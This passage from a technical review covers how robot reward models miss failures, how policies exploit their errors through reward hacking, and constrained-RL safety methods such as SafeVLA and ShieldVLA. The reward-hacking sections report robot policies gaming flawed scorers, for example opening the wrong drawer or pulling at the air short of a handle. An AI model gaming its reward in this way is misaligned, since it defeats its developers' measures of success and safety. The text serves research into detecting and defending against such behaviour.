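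Mistakes that look like progress were harder to detect. When a robot put an object in the wrong place, the general-purpose models were barely more likely to report a drop in progress than at any other time. Robometer, one of the better specialised models at detecting these mistakes, caught at most half of them. This weakness could matter a great deal in training, since *CriticHack* (2026) found that training against either Robometer or RoboReward 8B increased both successes and wrong-object failures.

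RRM-Bench-1K also measures only the state of the task. The shelf counts because the robot's task was to put books on it, but a model could ignore the guest's soup without losing marks.

A separate test gives less reason to think that training on failures is enough. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each one had succeeded. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures labelled correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77, and RoboReward 8B scored 0.62. Five of the specialised models could be compared directly with the general-purpose models they were built from, and all five did worse. Training on failures from one collection seems to make a model better on that collection and sometimes worse on others.

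RoboReward also made both kinds of error on FailBench, accepting some failures and rejecting some successes. It recognised none of the 30 failures in a source that contained no successes. More than half of its errors overall were shared with a model that calls almost everything a failure, so most of those shared errors must have been successes that it rejected. "Over-optimistic" is a fair description of the models in the lid video, but not of every reward model in every setting.

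### Have pretrained models already seen enough accidents?

Tian and colleagues accept that the web data used to train VLMs include plenty of crashes, spills and falls, but argue that they rarely show robots failing in the relevant ways or indicate how much a person would mind. VLMs may therefore need robot-specific data to recognise bad behaviour.

Sudhakar and colleagues also found evidence that models miss small errors. Gemini 3 could tell which of two frames showed more progress only 54.7% of the time on simulated kitchen tasks and 55.4% of the time on recordings of real robots. Some of the robot failures were caused by a gripper that was a millimetre out of line. Sudhakar and colleagues suspect that web data contain few such failures because published robot datasets mostly show successes.

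The objection is stronger for large, visible accidents. In the test by Liang and colleagues, general-purpose models reported falls much more often when an object had been dropped than they usually did, and on FailBench they beat nearly all the specialised models. A general-purpose model is probably a good starting point for detecting accidents such as a dropped plate, but a poor one for detecting that an accident is about to happen.

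### Is the missing information force and touch?

Tian and colleagues argue that videos must contain enough information for reward models to do better, because human evaluators judged the attempts well without force or touch sensors. They are responding to the objection that more videos of failures won't help much because the information that separates good behaviour from bad, such as how hard a gripper squeezes, isn't in the video.

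That works for contact that is easy to see, such as a lid hitting a bowl, but less well for contact that is hard to see. On FailBench's assembly tasks, where success depends on whether a part is fully seated, the best of the 13 models scored only 0.60. Cropping around the important part of the picture raised Gemini 3 Flash's average across all sources by 2.3 points, so part of the problem is that the evidence fills only a small part of the frame. But even with cropping, the model scored just 0.59 on the assembly tasks. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues didn't use these signals, so we don't know how much they would have helped.

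Safety probably depends more than reliability does on signals that video can miss, such as contact force. A gripper resting on someone's finger and a gripper crushing it can look almost identical on video, but a force sensor would show a large difference. A robot that works near people would need both better sensors and better failure data, because they solve different parts of the problem.

### Would uncertainty estimates do instead?

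Collecting examples of failure is expensive, and collecting dangerous ones near people is unacceptable. Developers could instead have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty, and ignore its score or ask a person when that uncertainty is high. Tian and colleagues reply that without examples of bad behaviour, nobody can check how often the model wrongly scores it highly.

The false-positive rate is the share of bad attempts that the model approves. If the test data contain only successes, there are no bad attempts to count and the rate is undefined. A developer can still use successes to set an alarm threshold that only 5% of them trigger. This fixes the rate of false alarms, but the developer can't tell whether the threshold would catch 90% of harmful attempts or 2%. Navasardyan and colleagues note that most monitors based on a policy's internal signals use thresholds set this way, because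 the method requires no failures.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty alone is a weak signal. In a failure-detection test on seven tasks by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, a method based on token uncertainty had an average F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.81 for Robometer. Uncertainty also can't flag a confident mistake, such as a score that rises smoothly through a collision.

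Uncertainty estimates would be most useful when the camera view doesn't show what matters, but current models don't provide them in those cases. None of the 27 models and model versions that Liang and colleagues tested could report that a view was insufficient. Most of the models that compared pairs of frames reported progress even when neither frame showed any of the task. A simple "can't tell" output would already be an improvement, and developers could test it without collecting examples of accidents.

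### Tests that measure harm itself

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) comes closest to testing whether reward models detect danger. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, requires VLMs to classify simulated clips of robots working near people as safe operation, a collision with a person or a collision with the surroundings. The correct labels come from the simulator's record of every contact rather than from human judgement. The models' answers were often visually plausible but physically wrong, especially for collisions with the surroundings. These were general VLMs, not reward models, but most reward models are built on VLMs and may well have the same weakness.

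Other safety benchmarks test policies. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) evaluated 24 VLAs in simulation and found that their ranking by success differed from their ranking by safety. In a small trial on a real SO-101 arm, some attempts also succeeded unsafely. *MANIGUARD* (2026), which covers household tasks in simulation and on a real Franka arm, found that safety was distinct from task completion. The simulator in *OopsieVerse* (2026) tracks damage to objects separately from task progress.

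These benchmarks could also test reward models. Researchers would have the models score attempts that finished the task but broke a safety rule, then compare those scores with the scores for safe successes. A model that detects harm should score the unsafe attempts lower. If the two groups get the same scores, training a robot on those scores would not favour safe behaviour.

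## What happens when a policy exploits errors in its reward model?

When a reward model overrates some behaviour, training makes the robot do more of it. The scores rise, but the robot gets no better at its task and may get worse. This is called *reward hacking*. A reward model that does well on stored videos can still be exploited, because those videos show what earlier policies did, and training changes what the robot does.

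Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, demonstrate the problem with a simulated arm that has to open a drawer. One of them compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which clip in each pair had the higher true reward, and they trained a scorer on the answers. The scorer was right on 97% of the comparisons held back for testing. They then used it in a planner. At each step, the planner generates 256 variations on the movement an imitation policy would make, scores them all, and executes an average weighted towards those with the highest scores.

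The imitation policy alone opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs. When the planner followed the scores closely, it opened the drawer in 0 of 20. In one recorded run, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. The same search opened the drawer every time when the simulator's true reward replaced the scorer, so the scorer caused the failures.

The test was too easy because it used pairs of clips that a person could tell apart, while the planner's 256 variations are all much alike. The labeller had answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs, and the planner seems to have needed those close pairs. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the pairs the labeller could decide, it never opened. Another scorer ranked 88% of held-back pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of just 0.07 with the true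 reward across the planner's proposals.

### When most rewarded attempts are failures

A weak starting policy makes false positives more damaging. Suppose a reward model rewards 90% of successes and 10% of failures. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it would be 90% accurate. The table shows how it would score 1,000 attempts by policies of different quality.

| True success rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Attempts rewarded | Share of rewards that go to failures |
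|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 14% | 68% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 26% | 31% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 82% | 1% |

The reward model is the same in every row. When the true success rate is 5%, a tenth of the failures outnumber all the successes.

Whether the reward model's errors ruin training depends on whether they follow a pattern. In the simplest kind of training, the next policy reproduces the rewarded attempts in the same proportions. After one round, true success rises from 5% to 32%. If the errors are random, each round multiplies the odds of success by nine (0.9/0.1), so true success reaches 81% after the second round and 97% after the third.

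Suppose the wrongly rewarded failures all show the same behaviour, such as holding a plate above the tub, which the reward model always mistakes for a plate in the tub. After one round, the policy does this in 68% of its attempts. The share of attempts that earn a reward rises from 14% to 97%, while true success levels off at about 30%. With random errors, the rewarded share at the same stage would be 36%, so a developer who looked only at the reward would think the policy that exploits the error was doing far better.

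After practicing with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's unreliable scores, a robot arm still succeeded more often at opening a drawer, perhaps because the errors in those scores were scattered enough to cancel out.

Starting with a strong policy gives some protection, but only while the policy keeps behaving much as before. Bakshi and Bose's imitation policy opened the drawer every time, but the search still led the arm to movements that the policy would not have made on its own and that the scorer scored too highly.

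### The reward rises and success never comes

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) reports a case of reward hacking in simulation. A robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, and an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, judged after every step whether the task was done. Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero. The model tended to give the reward too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

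A low false-positive rate is reassuring only if the reward model recognises successes much more often than it rewards failures. Gumbsch and colleagues cut three successful demonstrations into clips that ended at different moments and had the VLM judge each clip. It wrongly rewarded 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, but recognised only 0.6% of those in which it was finished. A clip of the unfinished task was therefore about nine times as likely to earn the reward as a clip of the finished task.

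Scoring a policy at every step gives it many chances to collect a false reward. Gumbsch and colleagues chose this set-up to make the effect clear. In their other experiments, the vision-language model scored each attempt once, at the end.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training starts. A second VLM sees the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong, and it proposes a new instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the proposal if it improves

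(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips recognised)

and repeats this 100 times. Under this formula, a one-point fall in false positives is worth as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them. An instruction that never gives a reward would therefore score almost perfectly, so Gumbsch and colleagues run the search ten times and keep the best result.

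| Simulated task | Unfinished clips wrongly rewarded | Finished clips recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

Policies trained with the new instructions did better than those trained with the originals, with success rates up to 40% higher on one set of simulated tasks. Most of the other reward models compared, including RoboReward, led to little or no success on those tasks.

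Rewards did become rare. A policy that succeeds in 5% of its attempts at the nut task, with 14.9% of successes recognised, would earn a reward less than once in 100 tries. The zeros in the table also come from unfinished stretches of successful demonstrations, so they are weak evidence about the failures a policy might encounter in training. Some of the new instructions fit the sample clips in odd ways. One calls a blue stick red, and another counts a box as closed only if the robot has also lifted it off the table. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method could overfit if the scene looks different during training.

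### More candidates, more chances to be wrong

Errors in a score can affect the robot even if the policy doesn't change. With best-of-N selection, the robot executes the highest-scored of N proposals, and a larger N makes it more likely that at least one is bad but overrated. If 20% of a policy's proposals are good and 1% are dangerous movements that the scorer rates highest of all, the robot will execute a dangerous movement whenever the N proposals include one, even if they also include good ones.

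| N | Chance of at least one good proposal | Chance of at least one overrated dangerous proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 5% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 26% |
| 75 | almost 100% | 53% |

Beyond about 30 proposals, there is almost nothing left to gain, but the danger keeps growing.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), using π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark. The robot has to complete tasks while grasping objects properly and avoiding obstacles and human hands. They ran each case ten times at each N from 1 to 75.

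The scorer, which the researchers call a verifier, was a physics simulator that predicted the next five steps of each proposal and weighted safety and progress equally. The researchers then deliberately broke it in three ways: they added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, made the simulated arm respond too weakly, or made it respond too strongly. These errors affected only the scoring.

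| Selection | Completed safely | Broke a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, imperfect verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Overall, selection with a bad verifier was still slightly better than no selection. But the imperfect verifiers achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion and only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations, so their errors limited the improvement in safety more than the improvement in reliability.

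Some individual tasks went much worse. When the robot had to place a frying pan and the verifier had position errors, going from 5 to 75 proposals raised the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, while their true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Safe completion stayed near zero, whereas it reached 100% with a perfect verifier. On the hardest tasks involving people, with the over-responsive arm, going from 30 to 75 proposals reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Predicted reward also fell in these tasks, so the decline may not be reward hacking. Khattar and colleagues picked out both examples after seeing the results.

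Their count of missed dangers is stronger evidence, since it covers 40 cases instead of a few selected ones. As N grew, the robot more often chose an action that broke a constraint although the verifier had predicted it to be safe. Such choices rose from 17 to 50 with the under-responsive arm and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive one. Discarding every proposal that the verifier predicted to be unsafe would not have prevented any of them.

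### What happened on real robots

*CriticHack* provides the clearest measurement of reward hacking on hardware. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained policies in simulation, using either Robometer's scores or a programmed reward based on how far the middle drawer had opened. They then tested the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

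| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the programmed reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Someone looking only at the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer worked. Wrong-drawer failures differed by 14.2 points between the two rewards, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The policies learned the habit in simulation, so the trials show that a hack can carry over to a real robot, but they don't show that training on a real robot produces one.

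Robometer did score success slightly higher than opening the wrong drawer. In simulation, its average score for the starting policy's attempts was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. But with a penalty of strength β for departing from the reference policy, and only light training, the share p of an outcome changes according to

d(log p) / d(1/β) = average score of that outcome − average score of all attempts

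The difference is 0.32 for successes and 0.29 for wrong-drawer failures, so training makes both more common at nearly the same relative rate. Both replace attempts in which the robot achieved almost nothing.

The usual accuracy figures don't show that the reward model scores some failures about as highly as successes, because most failures are harmless and score low. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

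Two other experiments involved false rewards during training on a real arm. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a Franka arm to put a lid on a pot. With its original instruction, the VLM often gave false rewards, and the arm learned a substantially weaker policy than with Demo2Reward. After about 100 attempts, the success rate with Demo2Reward was 20% higher, about the same as with a programmed reward. In Robometer's corn-and-pot task, RoboReward gave high scores for picking up the wrong object, and the policy did not improve. The measured harm in both experiments was poor learning. The evidence that exploiting errors can increase safety violations comes from simulation.

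There is still reason to expect harm on real robots. The reward models that Tian and colleagues tested gave high scores to an attempt in which a lid hit a bowl. If a careless route to the table is also faster, training on such scores would make the policy take it more often.

### How well do the defences work?

Bakshi and Bose tried several defences on the same drawer task, which makes the defences easier to compare. "Hard search" means the planner follows the highest scores closely.

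| Method | Drawer opened, scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels | Drawer opened, scorer trained on 300 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gentle search | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard search, five scorers with a penalty for disagreement | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Search strength calibrated on 100 ranked pairs of proposals | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

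**Staying near the reference policy** slows reward hacking but doesn't fix the errors in the reward model. In *CriticHack*, wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from the starting policy. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of simulated attempts, so the failure could become more common without the policy learning a new behaviour. A distance that is safe for one task may also be unsafe for another. Bakshi and Bose found that true reward rose and then fell in two simulated walking tasks, but fell from the start when an arm opened a drawer or slid a plate.

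**Softer selection** has a clearer justification. If a planner spreads its choice evenly over the best k of N proposals, Bakshi and Bose's bound becomes

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ√(N/k − 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the proposals. For the single best of 256, the square root is about 16. For the best 64, it is about 1.7. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top proposal scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best 64 average about 1.3 above it. Choosing the top one therefore guarantees a gain only if the errors vary less than about 18% as much as the scores do. Choosing among the best 64 tolerates errors up to about 73%.

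In practice the benefit is modest. When Khattar and colleagues chose randomly among 75 proposals, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% with the under-responsive arm and from 9.5% to 7.2% with the over-responsive one. The best degree of randomness depended on which of the three kinds of error the verifier had, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

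Calibration can mean adjusting either the score or how heavily the planner relies on it. Khattar and colleagues adjusted the score by refitting the weights on safety and progress. Violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1% with the under-responsive arm and from 8.5% to 9.2% with position errors. In the position-error case, the fitting procedure gave safety a weight of zero. The procedure maximised an average of safety and progress, so it could drop a noisy safety score.

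Bakshi and Bose instead adjusted how much the planner relied on the scorer. They ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true reward, then set the search strength according to how well the scorer matched those rankings. This worked in every drawer run, mainly because it made the planner search very little. With the scorer trained on human labels, it turned the search off. The arm still did slightly worse than the imitation policy alone, so the calibration prevented damage but didn't improve the robot's performance.

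It also matters who ranks the proposals, because a person who misses the same errors as the scorer can't reveal them. The arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs when the person who had labelled the training clips did the ranking, but in all 10 when the other author did it.

**Fresh labels during training** look like the most promising defence. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the planner's own attempts and added the penalty for disagreement between five scorers. The arm then opened the drawer in all 10 runs and earned a higher true reward than the imitation policy, which no other use of 500 labels achieved. The labels in this test appear to be synthetic, and people would make more systematic mistakes.

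*CriticHack* supports the idea in a different way. The researchers trained a small success checker on 384 correctly labeled simulated attempts, most of them made by policies from earlier training runs. Training a policy with this checker raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 points using Robometer, and did not increase wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the checker's score by Robometer's was no better than using the checker alone. For a factory robot with one job, a few hundred checked outcomes may be more useful than a general reward model.

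People could find the false rewards by reviewing only the rewarded attempts. In the base-rate example with 5% true success, they would watch 140 of 1,000 attempts and could remove all 95 false rewards. As the robot improves, they would have more rewarded attempts to review, but by then false rewards are rare and spot checks may be enough.

**Several reward models** help when they disagree about the overrated behaviour. In the drawer task, five scorers trained on the same synthetic labels disagreed about the unfamiliar positions the arm reached, and penalising disagreement restored success to 10 of 10. Scorers trained on the human labels shared a mistake, so the penalty barely helped. Their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Averaging Robometer and RoboReward would probably not have helped with the cabinet either, because both gave wrong-drawer failures nearly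 the same average score as successes.

A developer can also look for exploitable errors before training. *CriticHack* does this by running the starting policy between 120 and 512 times, labeling the outcomes, and checking whether any known type of failure scores above the attempts it would replace. This correctly predicted the result in all nine of the paper's studies, including seven predictions made before training. The check requires far fewer attempts than a training run, which uses 5,040, but it works only for failures that the starting policy already makes and that someone has thought to label.

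### Would a programmed reward be safer?

A *programmed reward* is a hand-written rule, such as one that measures how far a drawer has opened. A *formally specified* reward expresses the goal as a logical formula that a program can check, such as "all four dishes are eventually in the tub, and the arm is always at least 10 cm from the bowl". If the measurements are right, neither kind of reward can count the wrong drawer as the right one. In the *CriticHack* simulations, the programmed reward raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

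But a programmed reward doesn't measure anything its author left out. The same reward measured only the middle drawer. When training began from one of the two starting policies, the share of simulated attempts in which the robot pulled the upper drawer further open rose by about 5 percentage points. That share includes attempts in which the robot also opened the middle drawer.

On a real robot, the reward also has to be based on something the robot can measure. In the lid task, Gumbsch and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the gripper ended within about 3 cm of a set position. This test would pass a robot that had dropped the lid on the way and fail one that placed it perfectly on a pot someone had moved. Humanoid keeps its rewards simple for similar reasons. It doesn't reward speed separately, because later rewards already count for less.

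Training in a simulator solves the measurement problem, since the simulator has the exact position of every object, and it allows some repairs that aren't possible with a real camera. *CriticHack* took the final state of each simulated attempt, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%, with the same success rate. However, the repair can also hide safety failures. If the arm knocked over a bowl of soup that the instruction didn't name, the new images would show the bowl upright, and the reward model could not penalise the spill.

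Even an exact reward in a simulator measures only what happens in the simulator. Policies trained on the programmed drawer reward succeeded in about 31% of simulated attempts but in 20% of trials on the real arm, where the drawer had to open slightly further. The verifiers in the best-of-N study were also programmed rewards. Their scoring rules were correct, but they approved unsafe actions because they used wrong object positions or arm dynamics.

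Even the perfect verifier in that study didn't prevent every violation. Its score added safety and progress together, so an action that moved an object far enough towards its goal could get the highest score despite a predicted collision.

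## Can safety be trained as a limit instead of a reward?

Developers can train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average *safety cost*, a number that records harm or danger in a rollout separately from the reward, below a limit. In simulation and in one small trial on a real arm, policies trained this way caused less harm than policies trained on task reward alone. But the limit applies to an average over many rollouts, and it is only as reliable as the measurement of those costs.

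### Paying for collisions with successes

The simpler approach is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a collision costs 5.

| Policy | Success rate | Collision rate | Average score | Within a 1% collision limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 95% | 3% | 0.95 − 5 × 0.03 = 0.80 | No |
| Careful | 80% | 1% | 0.80 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.75 | Yes |

Training with the penalty favours the fast policy, because its 15 extra successes per hundred attempts outweigh its two extra collisions. A 1% limit on collisions rules out the fast policy no matter how often it succeeds.

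A penalty above 7.5 points would also make the careful policy win, but the developer can't know that number in advance because it depends on which policies training can reach. A penalty above 80 points would be too large, because even the careful policy would score below zero and a robot that never moves would beat both policies. It is usually easier to say how many collisions are acceptable than how many successes a collision is worth.

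### How many successes are unsafe?

*SafeVLA-Bench* shows how far success and safety diverge in existing policies. It checks each simulated attempt against up to eight kinds of limit. An attempt counts as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, an object outside the task moves more than 5 mm, or the robot tilts something it is carrying by more than 15°. A limit doesn't apply if the task requires breaking it, as when a bottle has to be tilted into a wine rack.

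On tabletop tasks, 15 policies had success rates above 90%, yet 18% to 28% of their attempts were unsafe. The gap was wider on kitchen tasks. Five policies attempted the same kitchen tasks from the same starting conditions:

| Policy | Success rate | Attempts with no violation | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 46% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 46% |
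| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 47% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 46% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% |

The success rate nearly doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, while the share of safe attempts hardly changes. Failures tend to be less safe than successes. In the benchmark's 18,000 other attempts, mostly on tabletop tasks, 58% of failures broke a limit, compared with 22% of successes. Making a robot more reliable can therefore make it somewhat safer, but it didn't in these kitchens.

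The exact percentages depend on strict thresholds. Pushing a neighbouring object 6 mm counts as unsafe, and in the task of moving something from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit. That may reflect the task or the threshold more than the policies. The scenes also contain no people, and the simulator's contact forces are imprecise. In the small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

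Two of the 18 tabletop policies had been trained with reinforcement learning, and they ranked tenth and fifteenth for safety. A reward for success alone can't teach a policy to choose the safer of two successful attempts, because both get the same score. The benchmark's developers therefore built 607 pairs of successful attempts, one safe and one unsafe, from matching starting positions, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. Its share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. This training teaches the policy to prefer safer successes, but it doesn't set a limit on how much harm is acceptable.

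### A penalty that training adjusts

*Constrained reinforcement learning* builds the limit into the problem:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the total reward in a rollout, C is its total safety cost, d is the limit, and E is the average over the policy's rollouts. If C is the number of collisions in a rollout, then d = 0.01 allows an average of at most one collision per hundred rollouts.

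The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty, but lets training find the size of the penalty. This adjustable penalty is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

and repeats three steps:

1. The robot makes a batch of attempts, and the developer's software records the reward and cost of each.
2. The software changes the multiplier to λ + α(average cost − d), or to zero if the result is negative. The number α sets how fast λ changes.
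3. A method such as PPO updates the policy to earn more reward minus λ times the cost.

If the limit for the earlier fast and careful policies is 0.01, λ starts at 5 and α = 50, the fast policy scores higher at first. Its average cost of 0.03 is 0.02 above the limit, so λ rises by 1 each round. At λ = 7, the fast policy still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.73, but at λ = 8 the careful policy does, by 0.72 to 0.71. The careful policy's cost is exactly at the limit, so λ stops rising. If its cost were lower, λ would fall and training would put more weight on success again.

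In real training, the policy changes gradually and λ rises only after collisions have happened. Tayal and Nambi (2026) warn in *ShieldVLA* that λ can swing up and down and that the result is sensitive to the training settings. A run of bad batches can push λ so high that the policy becomes too cautious. Collisions then become less frequent, λ falls, and the collisions return.

### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to VLAs. It has four stages: model the safety requirements, elicit many kinds of unsafe behaviour, constrain the policy through training, and assure the result through testing. Eliciting unsafe behaviour matters because a policy can't learn to avoid situations that never come up in training.

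A wheeled robot with an arm trains in Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated homes built for the purpose. It has to find and fetch objects in scenes with blind corners, fragile items and dangerous equipment. The simulator supplies the safety costs, so the robot doesn't have to recognise harm from video.

*SafeVLA* reports an 83.58% reduction in safety costs along with a 3.85% gain in task performance. A robot that starts out clumsy can improve on both measures at once, because collisions can also cause failures, for instance by loosening the robot's grip or knocking the target out of reach. In the penalty example, by contrast, the careful policy gave up successes to avoid collisions.

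The safety gain seems to vary a lot between tasks. In Tayal and Nambi's tests in five simulated settings, SafeVLA's method reduced average safety cost by 34% to 94% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Even within Safety-CHORES, the reduction was 86% for reaching a location but only 36% for fetching an object. Tayal and Nambi developed a competing method, so they had little reason to tune SafeVLA for its best performance.

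### What an average leaves out

A limit on average cost does not cap the cost of any single rollout. Ninety-nine rollouts with no cost and one with a cost of 100 have the same average as a hundred rollouts with a cost of 1 each. If the average is exactly at the limit, up to a quarter of rollouts can have a cost of four times the limit.

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how often this happens with simulated cars. They trained the cars using PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per drive.

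| Driving setting | Drives above the limit | Drives above four times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Medium | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| Hard | 39.2% | 31.6% |

On the hard setting, the policies must also have exceeded the limit on average. Since 31.6% of drives reached at least four times the limit and another 7.6% reached at least the limit, the average was at least 1.34 times the limit. The same calculation gives at least 1.1 times for the medium setting. Training may therefore fail to meet the limit, and even meeting it on average wouldn't protect any particular drive.

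An average can also hide a situation in which harm is nearly certain. Suppose a child reaches across the table in 1% of attempts, and the robot hits the child's hand every time but never hits anything otherwise. The robot meets a 1% collision limit, but at 2,000 attempts a day it would hit a hand about 20 times a day.

*VLSA* (2025) adds that a constraint used only in training does not enforce a boundary when the robot is working. Enforcing one requires a separate component, such as a safety filter, that acts while the robot moves.

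### Training for the last moment when harm is avoidable

ShieldVLA tries to make the policy respond to danger before any harm occurs. Tayal and Nambi start from a *safety margin*, ℓ, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has broken a safety rule. They then ask how bad the margin would get if the robot did everything possible to stay safe:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

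where s is the present situation. (The full version also gives later moments less weight.) If V is positive, the robot still has some way to stay safe. If it is negative, a violation is unavoidable.

Suppose an arm is moving towards a bowl of soup, and the margin is its distance from the bowl. The margin is now +6 cm, but the arm needs 8 cm to stop. Even with the hardest braking, the margin will fall to −2 cm, so V is −2. If the arm were 12 cm away at the same speed, V would be +4. A cost that counts only collisions would be zero in both cases, because the arm hasn't hit the bowl yet.

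Nobody can calculate V exactly from camera images, so ShieldVLA trains a network to estimate it for each situation and proposed action. The estimate decides which training signal applies:

- **Comfortably safe.** If the estimate is above a small threshold, PPO trains the policy on the task reward alone, with no safety penalty.
- **Near or past the edge.** If the estimate is at or below the threshold, training ignores the task reward and shifts the action in whichever direction raises the estimate.

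Training also adjusts the strength of the safety signal, based on whether the average cost is above a budget. The adjustment works much like a Lagrange multiplier but affects only the situations the network flags as unsafe. Tayal and Nambi argue that a penalty applied everywhere makes a policy too cautious even when there is no danger.

For two of the navigation settings, the margins come from a VLM, Qwen3-VL 8B, which answers five questions about each frame with a number between 0 and 1: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether they are touching, how hidden the obstacle is, and how much room there is to manoeuvre. A simple statistical model converts a fixed weighted sum of these answers into a margin, using one yes-or-no label per rollout for whether anything unsafe happened. The VLM is needed only for training, and the trained policy runs alone,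 with nothing to block an unsafe action.

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated settings, with 200 test attempts in each. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a violation.

| Simulated setting | SafeVLA success | ShieldVLA success | SafeVLA average cost | ShieldVLA average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a simple car past obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
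| Drive a small robot to a coloured ball | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Reach a location in a home | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetch an object in a home | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Reach past a cylinder with a Franka arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

The paper's main result is a 57% average reduction in cost and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. The success figure matches the table, but the cost reductions in the table average about 47%. The average would be 57% only if ShieldVLA's cost in the car task were zero, as stated in the paper's text, rather than the 1.30 listed in its results. Either figure is a clear improvement, although no policy completed its task safely in more than 68% of attempts.

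In a separate test on the coloured-ball task, Tayal and Nambi used the same learned safety estimate as an ordinary penalty in every situation. Average cost was 7.80, far below SafeVLA's 14.6, but the success rate was only 33%. Switching between the two training signals lowered the cost slightly, to 6.90, and raised the success rate to 54%. This suggests that most of the safety gain comes from estimating danger in advance, while the gain in success comes from not applying the penalty when the policy is safe.

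### Practising collisions in predicted video

A policy needs to experience collisions to learn which movements cause them. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy in video predicted by a learned world model, where collisions cause no physical damage.

For each starting scene, the policy proposes 16 attempts, which the world model simulates eight control steps at a time. One network scores progress from the predicted frames. Another uses the current predicted scene and the next eight movements to estimate the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The safety cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a long, safe approach doesn't dilute a short collision.

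SafeDojo then compares each attempt with the other 15. It works out how far the attempt's reward is above the group's average, in standard deviations, and does the same for its cost:

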